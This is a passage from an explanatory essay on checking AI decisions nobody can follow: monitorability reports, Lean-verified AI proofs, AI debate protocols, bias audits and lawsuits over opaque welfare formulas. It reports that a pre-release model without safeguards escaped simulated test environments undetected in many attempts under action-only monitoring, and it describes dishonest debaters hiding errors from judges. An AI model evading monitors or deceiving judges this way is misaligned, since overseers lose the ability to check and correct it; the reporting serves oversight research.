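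AISI has focused on measuring the problem and has made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability. Its May 2026 report drew on 25 expert interviews and identified more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate. In the summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI judges that current methods largely work for today's systems but rest on foundations that are likely to erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

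The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether developers could rely on monitoring a model's actions if its reasoning became unreadable. One of AISI's December results is evidence against relying on action monitoring alone. As 凤凰网科技 reports, when a monitor watched only its actions, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped the weakest of several simulated test environments undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with below 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64 per cent of all runs.

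Others want stricter conditions for release. The legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. Davies and Bearman describe a proposal by the researchers Shah and Dragan that would require a developer moving away from written reasoning to show that its AI is no harder to monitor. US Senator Chris Van Hollen questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's claims for its new model and called for an assessment of the risks.

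OpenAI also says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to situations outside its training. The system card does not define the limit, so outsiders cannot tell how close Astra came to it.

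## Checking an answer whose reasoning people cannot follow

People can sometimes check an answer even when nobody can follow the reasoning behind it. Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it had added 36 and 59, but anyone could confirm that the total was 95. The claim that a decision is too complex to explain can therefore be true even when the answer is easy to check. Checking is most reliable in mathematics, where AI systems produced hundreds of results in 2026 that almost nobody understood at first.

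### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A person or an AI model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean. A small part of the software, the kernel, then tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The test is the same whoever or whatever wrote the proof, and it works even if no one can follow the proof.

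In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns functions closely tied to prime numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days. But anyone who trusts Lean's kernel, the program that checks the proof, needs to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses.

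People still have to read that statement, because Lean cannot check whether it matches the claim in the accompanying paper. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz gave this warning about an earlier set of OpenAI results with Lean proofs. Szeider compared the statement with the paper for OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm, which refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. He found that the Lean statement correctly expressed the intended result, but with a weaker limit on the running time than the paper's main theorem.

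Some obvious facts are very hard to formalise, so a missing Lean proof is not a sign that a result is doubtful. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a classic proof that relies on a computer being able to combine strings of bits quickly. The blog's earlier account of the proof did not mention this fact because it is so plainly true, yet proving it in Lean is very complicated.

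Checking a proof also does not show why the theorem is true. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow recalls that as a graduate student in 1985 he spent many hours on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he started to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead of the details, and Fortnow had none. He says he really understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague had written a different proof.

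### How quickly people understood AI proofs

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was the easiest of the year's major results to check. The conjecture held that if a map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication, and can be reversed near every point, then it can be reversed everywhere. On 20 July 2026 Alpöge announced a map on lists of three numbers that disproves this, and credited the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to it. The map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can tell from the output which input produced it. A short calculation confirms this, and another confirms that the map can be reversed near every point. Lean checks appeared on the day of the announcement, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the map with Isabelle, another proof checker, in *Formal Verification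 of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

The mathematician Terence Tao published an explanation almost at once, on 21 July, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. He wrote that the formula looked like a massive miracle, because well over a thousand terms had to cancel, and then explained it geometrically in terms of multiplying polynomials. The cubic (z − 1)(z − 2)(z − 3) splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, so three different pairs give the same product. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move slightly, and one can still tell which root came from the linear factor. Multiplication can therefore be reversed locally but not globally, once the factors are scaled in a standard way.

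To finish the argument, Tao had to show that a certain set of these pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He confirmed this by calculation but had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen instead used simple properties to explain which terms appear in the formula. They left explaining the coefficients as an open problem, although Tao's construction does produce the whole map, including the coefficients.

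OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm took more work to understand. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand, verify and release the result. He recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. Impagliazzo called the first version they received completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before the release on 26 October. Computational Complexity reported that within two days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that aimed for simplicity instead of the fastest algorithm. Less than four weeks later, Siggy, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, outlined the argument in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026). Williams's team still planned to write a proof that people could read in full, and to hold review meetings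 into 2027.

In another case, two experts, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, simplified and strengthened a proof produced by an internal Anthropic model before anyone else saw it. The proof concerned the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had widely assumed that the time needed must grow roughly with the square of the list's length. In October, their paper *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) lowered the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. It also lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

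A proof that people write for other people can also be wrong. In 2019, two mathematicians announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, posed in 2009, which implies that, on most inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question by reading enormously less of the data than a classical computer would. They retracted the proof after a colleague found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma, as Aaronson recounts in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*.

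In November 2026 David Turturean found a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture using a research system at the company Physical Superintelligence and an unreleased Anthropic model. Aaronson (2026) reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the proof had a Lean certificate and that experts had understood it. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford had studied the proof with help from Anthropic's public models, and they published an account of it on 7 November. Blanc, Docter and colleagues' *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) organises the proof into four main steps and relates each to earlier research. They accepted weaker numerical bounds to make the main ideas clearer.

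These cases are evidence against assuming that reasoning nobody can follow will stay that way. Impagliazzo's complaint was true of the document he received, but simpler proofs were public within days of the release. Sometimes the explainers got a clearer argument by proving slightly less, much as a short rule may describe a model well except for a few cases, though Alman and Vassilevska Williams got one without proving less.

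However, the new proofs do not explain how the models found the results. O'Donnell's paper shows why the hypothesis is false, but not what happened inside OpenAI's model. A proof is enough for a mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a loan applicant who wants to know why a bank refused her needs to know what actually caused the decision.

### Results still waiting for readers

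All four results were famous or answered questions that specialists cared about, so they may give too optimistic a picture. OpenAI's October release had 722 manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model. The next day Aaronson wrote on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026), that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. He quoted the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the problems solved. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked GPT-6 Astra for a clear statement of what one component did, it had to combine claims from all over the paper.

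Fortnow thinks some critics of OpenAI's writing forget how badly people write proofs. He gave up trying to fully understand several celebrated human results, including the original proof of the PCP theorem in complexity theory, even after hearing the authors explain them. Other researchers eventually found clearer proofs of some of these results. His point about style is fair, but mathematicians had years to improve those proofs and did not receive hundreds of them in one night.

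Nobody appears to have published how many of the 722 manuscripts people have since digested. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "raw research data" and asks outside experts to act as "shepherds" for new results. Celebrated results get this attention first. In May, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances between points, the company solicited a companion paper from outside mathematicians, as Scientific American reported in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Even interested experts need time to understand a new proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that a proof extending his own 2016 theorem was correct because it reportedly had a Lean version, but he expected to take a while to digest it.

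The Xena Project found in November that about 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code. People have to check the other 400 or so, and errors do occur. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, traced the withdrawals to a sign error.

Mathematicians also want to learn from a proof, as well as check it. Aaronson argues in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that if people understood the ideas in all 372 results, they could use them to do new things, some of practical value. People can safely rely on a theorem that has a certificate, but they don't learn a method from the certificate.

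No leading theorist will spend a week simplifying the bank's 800 trees for Ana. The proof assistant Lean could verify that the trees give her 588 points, but it can't prove that she should not get the loan, because that isn't a mathematical statement.

### Teaching people what a machine has learned

People can sometimes learn an unfamiliar idea from a machine even without a proof or written explanation. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that strong players did not already have.

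The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. Many such patterns would be useless to people, so the researchers kept only those that were largely absent from human games and that helped another network improve when it trained on positions illustrating them. They then gave four top grandmasters chess puzzles based on these patterns, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles of the same kinds. All four did better than they had before seeing the solutions.

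The study had only four players, so ordinary practice could explain part of their improvement. They were also among the best in the world, and a beginner would probably have learned much less from the same positions. Still, the study suggests that some knowledge inside a network is hard to put into words but can be taught by example. An operator who cannot state a model's rule could at least show cases that the model treats alike.

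### Letting a judge check one step

Lean can check a long mathematical proof because every step is formal. Arguments about medicine, physics or lending contain steps that a person has to judge, and there may be far too many to judge one by one. To address this, *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decide which has won.

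Suppose one system defends its answer with an argument of about a million steps. It divides the argument into two halves and says what each half establishes. Its opponent says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this with that half, and after 20 rounds only one step remains, which the judge checks. If the opponent can always find the mistake when there is one, the judge can trust the outcome without reading the rest.

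*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of this idea with human debaters and judges, mostly using physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but does not know which step to challenge.

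Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be a product of smaller numbers, though nobody has found them. The honest debater says that the number has smaller factors and supports this with a standard mathematical test. The dishonest debater says it has none. He picks a number X and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but if the honest debater could always tell which, she could repeat the process to find the factors, which nobody can do. She can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and her opponent can say the same about her argument.

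A judge might still prefer the honest side here, because checking a number's factors is known to be much easier than finding them. Barnes and Christiano found no such difference in the physics questions. The dishonest debater supported his answer with a smaller claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. He then defended that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument was large and almost every step in it was sound.

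Random checks do not help much. If one step in 100,000 is false and the judge checks 500 of them, she has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust such an argument only if it is short enough to search or would remain correct unless it contained many mistakes. An applicant who finds no error in a bank's 300-page, machine-written justification has therefore learned little about whether it is sound.

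Even an argument that wins honestly may not be a faithful explanation. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert may reach a conclusion by intuition built from many examples, and then have to make a quite different argument that a lay judge can follow.

### Arguing without finding the flaw

*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a newer protocol that lets the honest side win without locating the error. One system, the prover, breaks its main claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover must then show that some of these probabilities are wrong, and the debate continues on a claim where the two disagree.

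This helps because the estimator can accept nearly every step of an argument and still doubt the conclusion. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps and the estimator gives each a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 per cent. A dishonest prover has to show that the estimates are too low, which is difficult if it does not know where the flaw in its argument lies.

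But the same tactic could defeat an honest prover. If its 1,000 steps are all true, it must convince the judge that each one's probability is even closer to 100 per cent, and it may be unable to show such a small difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that true claims have *stable* arguments, whose conclusions barely change when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. A diagnosis supported by ten independent symptoms may be stable because it survives some doubt about each, whereas a long chain of reasoning in which every step is necessary is not stable.

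Under this assumption, they prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. Previously, arguing honestly could require a calculation nobody could carry out. The theorem doesn't establish whether real decisions have stable arguments. A mathematical proof usually isn't stable, since one wrong step can ruin it, but Lean can check every step of a formal proof. Long arguments that are both fragile and informal remain hard to check.

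### When good results may be enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium without knowing for certain how it steadies mood. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that medical AI should meet the same standard as these drugs. If careful testing shows that an opaque system diagnoses patients more accurately than a readable one, choosing the readable one means missing some patients' diseases and giving others unnecessary tests. He thinks demands for explanation are unwarranted where people do not understand the underlying causes well anyway.

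Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, replies on London's own terms. If results are what matter, the relevant results are those of the final decisions, which people usually make after seeing the system's output. A more accurate system does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

Experiments have found that people can trust a good system too little or too much. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with and without advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time without the advice and 53.9 per cent with it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those using a system that was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those using a 75 per cent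 accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

Buijsman also argues that explanations improve a system over time. When someone successfully contests a decision, the operator needs to know what went wrong to fix it. Without explanations, a system's mistakes are hard to anticipate. Tesla's driving software, for example, mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway.

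London has a reasonable answer to the experiments. A drug trial tests what happens to patients when doctors prescribe the drug, so a proper trial of an AI system should test the doctors and the system together. A hospital that ran such a trial would find out whether its doctors ignored good advice. But many operators report only the model's accuracy, which is closer to testing a drug in a dish. Buijsman's evidence is a strong objection to that practice.

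The evidence for explanation itself is weaker, because the experiments show that opaque advice often fails to improve decisions, not that explained advice would do better. Buijsman also concedes that current methods of explaining AI systems usually fall short of what is needed. He therefore recommends changing the system's role so that people can explain the final decision without referring to the system's hidden reasoning. A bank might use an opaque model to flag entries in Ana's file that need a second look, while a loan officer makes the decision and gives her the reasons.

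### Auditing results across many cases

Buijsman attributes another outcome-based view to the philosopher Maya Krishnan, that people can detect discrimination from how a system's results are distributed, without knowing how the system works. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), is the best-known example of such an *outcome audit*. It examined a commercial score that American hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra care for complex health needs.

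The researchers had the scores and medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one hospital. They compared the number of chronic illnesses in Black and white patients with the same score. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, these patients should have been about equally ill. At the score where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

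The researchers could find this disparity without an explanation of any individual patient's score. To understand it, they needed to know that the system predicted how much a patient's care would cost, not how ill the patient would be. American health care spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on an equally ill white patient, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs even though it did not use race as an input. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of cost and health instead, the disparity fell by 84 per cent.

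That audit is good evidence for Krishnan's view, and it found a fault that individual explanations might have hidden. A hospital could have accurately told each Black patient that her score was low because her expected costs were low. The explanation would have sounded reasonable, and no single patient could have seen that the problem was the choice to predict costs.

An audit depends on a good measure of the right outcome. The hospital had records of how ill its patients were, whatever their score. A bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can measure its mistakes among borrowers much better than among rejected applicants. An auditor also has to think of the right comparison. A model could treat Black and white patients equally and still fail people with a rare disease that nobody counted separately.

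A patient can learn very little about her own case from the audit. To find out whether a particular woman just below the cut-off would have qualified under the corrected score, someone would have to run the new model on her record. The audit also would not reveal that the hospital had mixed up her file with another patient's, because one such error barely changes an average. Similarly, even if the bank's model were wrong about only 4 per cent of applicants in every group anyone thought to check, Ana would not know whether it was wrong about her.

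## Lawsuits against public agencies over unexplained formulas

People have sued several governments over formulas that officials could not or would not explain. A lawsuit can sometimes show whether a formula was wrong about one person, because a court can order the operator to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, in a stage called discovery. None of these formulas was a chatbot or known to be a neural network, so the cases mostly show whether a claim that a system is too complex to explain holds up when an expert can read the system.

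### Home care in Arkansas

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, used to receive 56 hours of home care a week from the state of Arkansas. In 2016 an assessor asked her the usual questions, typed in the answers and told her she would now get 32 hours. Her condition had not changed. That January, the Arkansas Department of Human Services had stopped letting nurses decide the hours and begun using a formula called Resource Utilization Groups. By May, 47 per cent of the people assessed had lost hours, 43 per cent had gained some and 10 per cent had no change, according to figures from their lawyers that Davis reported in *Judge: End care-hours setup* (2018).

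Nobody could tell Dobbs why, and the nurses blamed the computer. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the department in federal court on behalf of two other recipients, including an elderly woman named Ethel Jacobs. *ARChoices*, a Legal Aid of Arkansas handout for recipients, reports that the director of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the formula, could not explain it and knew of nobody in the department who could.

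Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who led the formula's design, could explain it but did not think recipients needed to follow it. In *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, he agrees that most people could not easily understand it, but argues that a formula that captures more of the complexity of people's needs will serve the public better, and that at some point people have to trust the experts who built it. "My washing machine isn't simple," he said. People come to trust a washing machine by looking at the clothes, but Dobbs had no such way to tell whether 32 hours was the right result or a fault.

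### What the formula was

The formula fills 16 printed pages of code, by Legal Aid's count. The assessor asks more than 280 questions, about 60 of which affect the result. The program uses the answers to place each person in one of 23 groups, and the state gives everyone in a group the same number of hours.

Other public bodies describe the same kind of formula in ordinary language. The Louisiana Administrative Code's *Resource Assessment and Allocation Process* covers the main categories in about a page. An official starts at the top of the list of categories and stops at the first one that fits. The process uses an index of how much help a person needs with everyday activities. *A RUG-III Case-Mix System for Home Care* (Bjorkgren, Fries and Shugarman, 2000) lists four of these activities: eating, using the toilet, moving in bed, and moving between places, such as from bed to chair. The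 group counts below come from the Canadian Institute for Health Information's *Resource Utilization Groups III Home Care*.

| Category | Who belongs in it (Louisiana's version, shortened) | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Special rehabilitation | At least 120 minutes of therapy in the past week | 3 |
| Extensive services | A ventilator, tracheostomy or intravenous feeding, with an index of 7 or more | 3 |
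| Special care | Cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis or quadriplegia with an index of 10 or more; some other serious conditions with 7 or more | 2 |
| Clinically complex | Diabetes, pneumonia, dialysis, chemotherapy and similar conditions | 4 |
| Impaired cognition | A score of 3 or more on a cognitive scale, with an index of 10 or less | 3 |
| Behaviour problems | Wandering, hallucinations, resisting care and similar problems, with an index of 10 or less | 3 |
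| Physical function | Everyone else | 5 |

The index then usually determines the group within the category. For people who need little physical help, the formula also uses their ability to prepare meals, manage their medicines and use a telephone.

A clerk could apply this written rule by hand, and its results can be explained briefly. In Louisiana's version, a woman with cerebral palsy and an index of 10 belongs in special care. If an assessor scores her one point lower on eating, her index is 9 and she drops four categories to physical function, unless something else on the list applies to her. The agency could explain this to her in a two-sentence letter, and she could reply that the assessor had misjudged how much help she needs to eat. Small differences in scoring mattered this much in Arkansas, where a 3 instead of a 4 on one of a few questions could reduce someone's care by dozens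 of hours a month. Fries answered that any such system will have people at the margin.

The published formula can also settle part of a dispute between Fries and Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer. De Liban said that catching pneumonia could reduce a person's hours. Fries denied this and said the formula accounts for pneumonia. Bjorkgren and colleagues calculated how much care people in each group received compared with the average client. People with impaired cognition and an index of 6 to 10 received 1.76 times the average. If one of them catches pneumonia, she moves up the list to the clinically complex category, where people with the same index received 1.17 times the average. A state that set its hours in proportion to these figures would cut her care by a third because she had fallen ill.

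Those figures include unpaid care by relatives and come from groups of about 30 people each. With paid care alone, the same move raises the figure from 0.33 to 0.56. What De Liban complained of could therefore happen under the published design, but whether it did depends on the hours Arkansas gave each group. The department chose those hours itself and, according to Legal Aid, admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind them. The choice of hours was the one part of the system that nobody could explain any longer, because of bad record-keeping.

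### The errors that came out in court

At the trial in October 2016, De Liban asked Fries to take Jacobs's assessment and sort her into a group. Fries worked through Jacobs's answers and put her in a different group than the department's software had. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that there had been a mistake and that Jacobs would get her hours back.

The department's software vendor had used a version of the formula that ignored diabetes. Fries later reported to the state that the omission had reduced care for about 19 per cent of recipients. He did not call it an error, since New York used the same version and he thought the choice between the two was marginal. His point about the design is fair, and the list that Bjorkgren and colleagues published in 2000 also omits diabetes. But because there were two versions, recipients needed to know which one the state was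 using. The vendor also admitted a fault in the code for cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours.

Both faults were simple. "The program did not count your diabetes" fully explains why someone was put in the wrong group. The department missed this error because no one there could work through a case and compare the answer with the computer's. Recipients had no chance of finding it. Of the 196 who appealed at one stage before the ruling, nine won.

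### How well it predicted need

Fries's defence also assumes that the formula's complexity made it accurate. Bjorkgren and colleagues tested this on 804 people seeking home care in Michigan. The formula explained 33.7 per cent of the variation in the cost of their care, with an hour of unpaid family care counted at half the weight of an hour from a home health aide. Predicting the average cost for everyone would score 0 per cent, and a perfect prediction would score 100. For paid care alone, the figure was 26.3 per cent. It fell to 7.0 per cent without the rehabilitation groups, which partly predict therapy from the fact that a person is receiving therapy.

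Later results vary. *Signs of Inequality?* cites studies in several countries that found 37.3 to 43.5 per cent for paid and unpaid care together. *Resource Utilization Groups in transitional home care* (Bolster-Foucault and Holyoke, 2023) reports 23.34 per cent among patients going home from hospital in Ontario.

A formula can help divide a budget among thousands of people without being accurate about each of them, and Fries had designed this one mainly to describe groups. The care people receive is also an imperfect measure of what they need. Arkansas nevertheless used the formula to set each person's hours of paid help, the task on which it performed worst in Michigan. Fries had recommended letting staff adjust the results and phasing in changes for existing recipients. He said the state ignored this advice, and he called that decision "really stupid".

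### What the judges ordered

Jacobs's two main claims were that the state had to decide her hours by standards people could find out, and that its letter had to tell her why it was cutting them. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the federal district court for eastern Arkansas ruled for the state on the standards and for Jacobs on the letter. Judge D.P. Marshall called the claim she lost "the core of the case" when he set the lawyers' fees in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2017).

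He let the department keep using the formula but ordered it to explain in plain terms why it was reducing benefits, with specific references to the method, and to be as specific as reasonably practicable about the person's health. The department then began sending lists of which answers had changed since the previous year. These lists help someone whose assessor scored her differently, but they would not have helped Jacobs find the missing diabetes rule, because that fault was in the program rather than in her answers.

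Suing was also an expensive way to get an explanation. The fee order implies that Jacobs's lawyers asked to be paid for about 758 hours of work, and the judge allowed half. Jacobs had died by then, and the award went to Legal Aid on behalf of her estate.

A second lawsuit, in state court, concerned how the department had adopted the formula. Judge Wendell Griffen ruled in May 2018 that the public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change, and he barred the department from using the formula until it had adopted a proper rule. The department brought the formula back within days through an emergency rule. Griffen suspended that rule and held the department in contempt, but the state Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding 5–2 in 2019, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

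The ban hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. By the end of August 2018, 1,869 people accepted into the programme were waiting for their first hours of care. The department said it had no other approved way to set those hours. The head of a local agency for the elderly, who agreed that the cuts had been wrong, told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that 30 hours "still goes a long way" for someone with none. The department adopted the formula again after five public hearings, then dropped it in January 2019 and began estimating how many minutes of help each person needed with tasks such as dressing and bathing.

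The new method led to much the same complaint. Jacquelyn Dearmore's care fell from 143 to 103 hours a month, and according to the allegations in *Elder v. Putnam* (2021), the letter did not mention that this was a reduction. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), the federal appeals court for the region saw no fundamental difference between this case and Jacobs's and let the lawsuit go ahead. Minutes per task are much easier to understand than 23 groups, but somebody evidently still has to write the explanation.

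### Disability budgets in Idaho

Idaho built its own formula to set yearly budgets for adults with severe disabilities. Around 2011, some budgets fell by as much as 42 per cent. When people asked how the state had calculated them, it refused to disclose the formula and called it a trade secret, even though the public programme had no competitors.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued in 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and obtained the formula and the records behind it. The formula used data on past cases to estimate what a person's care would cost. The data turned out to be so flawed that the state had discarded most of them at the start and built the formula on the rest. Once an expert had the formula, which the state had kept secret, she could follow the calculation easily and found a reason to distrust the results.

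The appeal process had not revealed any of this. According to Richard Eppink, the ACLU's lawyer, the officials who heard appeals could not understand the formula either, and said they lacked the authority and expertise to question its result. If an agency trusts a formula because experts built it, and its appeal officials defer to the formula, nobody checks the result at any stage.

In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a preliminary order against the cuts because Idaho had not explained in its letters why individual budgets had gone down. In 2016 the trial judge went further than Marshall had in Arkansas and ruled that the formula itself was too unreliable to satisfy the Constitution. The state agreed to replace it with one that people could understand.

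### Teachers' scores in Houston

Houston's school district rated its teachers with a *value-added* score, which compares how much a teacher's pupils improved on tests with how much a statistical model predicted they would. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its code secret. The district used the scores in deciding whose contracts to end, and the teachers' union sued.

This formula was more plausibly complex than the ones in Arkansas and Idaho. The model estimates many teachers' scores together, using several years of results for all their pupils, so correcting one teacher's data could change the scores of others. The district gave teachers this reason for refusing to recalculate individual scores. During the lawsuit, it conceded that it had never checked the scores it received from SAS and that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The union's expert saw much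 more of the code than any teacher could, but he could not reproduce the scores either.

In May 2017 the federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure. A score could be wrong because of a typing mistake or a fault in the code, he reasoned, and a teacher who could not recompute it had no way to find out. He did dismiss a separate claim that using the scores was irrational, because the constitution allows a public employer to use a blunt instrument. He also left the company's secrets alone. If a secret method is incompatible with a fair procedure, the remedy is for the district to stop using it to dismiss people. (Disputes in which a vendor itself fights disclosure raise further questions, which come later.)

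The ruling only allowed the claim to go to trial. The district settled that October and agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers had no way to verify the scores.

### Fraud risk in the Netherlands

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to look for fraud in benefits and taxes. It combined records from different agencies, such as those on people's work, housing, debts and benefits, and flagged some people for investigation. The authorities applied it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods and did not routinely tell people that it had flagged them.

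Civil rights groups challenged the law behind SyRI before the district court in The Hague. The state refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, saying that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. That reason deserves some weight, because a published list of fraud indicators would help people conceal fraud.

The Dutch state told the court that SyRI was a simple comparison of files that involved no self-learning software, instead of claiming that it was too complex to explain. The judges replied that they could not check this because the state had given them no information to check it against. They ruled in February 2020 without learning what the formula was. They found that the law gave too little insight into how the system worked to justify the intrusion into private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, and that the law therefore had no binding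 force. The government did not appeal.

The judges gave little credit to this unsupported claim of simplicity, and an unsupported claim of complexity deserves the same treatment. The government might have met much of the objection without publishing its indicators by letting an independent body examine them in confidence.

### Why complexity is not a defence

The American cases rest on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of *due process*, which bars a state from taking away a person's liberty or property without a fair procedure. Benefits that someone already receives count as property, and so do some public jobs. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give people on welfare its reasons and a hearing before it stops their payments. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) added a test for how much procedure is due. A court weighs what the person stands to lose, the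 risk of a wrong decision under the current procedure, how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government.

The purpose of giving reasons is to let people contest the decision at a hearing. In Dearmore's case, the Eighth Circuit quoted earlier rulings that the "right to be heard has little reality or worth unless one is informed". For example, a woman who does not know that her hours depend on diabetes will not know to bring her doctor's letter about it.

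The complexity of the formula does not directly matter here. The Eighth Circuit listed cases from Alaska, Illinois and North Carolina in which judges had ruled against agencies, or let claims against them proceed, at an early stage. The family in the Illinois case learned from the letter only that the cut was based on the individual assessment and the medical documents, and they would have been just as uninformed if the rule had been two lines long.

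Complexity could even count against the agency. A formula with more steps has more places for a mistake, so a wrong decision is more likely and letting people check it is more valuable. An agency might reply that such a formula is more burdensome to explain, and *Mathews* does give weight to that burden. In Arkansas the burden would have been light, because the software had each person's answers and the group those answers put them in. The department could have printed the deciding answers in the letter.

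The principle also protects people less than the victories suggest, because it entitles them only to a procedure. An agency can explain its decision well and still provide too little care. Arkansas cut Dobbs's hours again after rewriting its letters. The Houston ruling allowed the district to rely on a crude measure as long as teachers could contest it. The Idaho ruling did address the quality of the formula, but only after years of litigation had put the formula's data before a judge.

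### The case for the formulas

In defence of the formula, the Arkansas department says that the federal agency overseeing Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme that pays for the care, approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. When the state court barred the formula in 2018, a federal official wrote that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The state also argued that the old system had been open to favouritism. Two nurses might give the same person different hours of care, and neither had to say why. Recipients answered that the state had shown no evidence of such bias.

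The general argument is sound, and comparing people with machines supports it, since a nurse's stated reasons may not be her real ones. A formula gives the same hours of care to everyone with the same answers. It can also correct decisions that were too generous to people who knew how to ask. More than four in ten of the people assessed in Arkansas gained hours, so they had little reason to sue.

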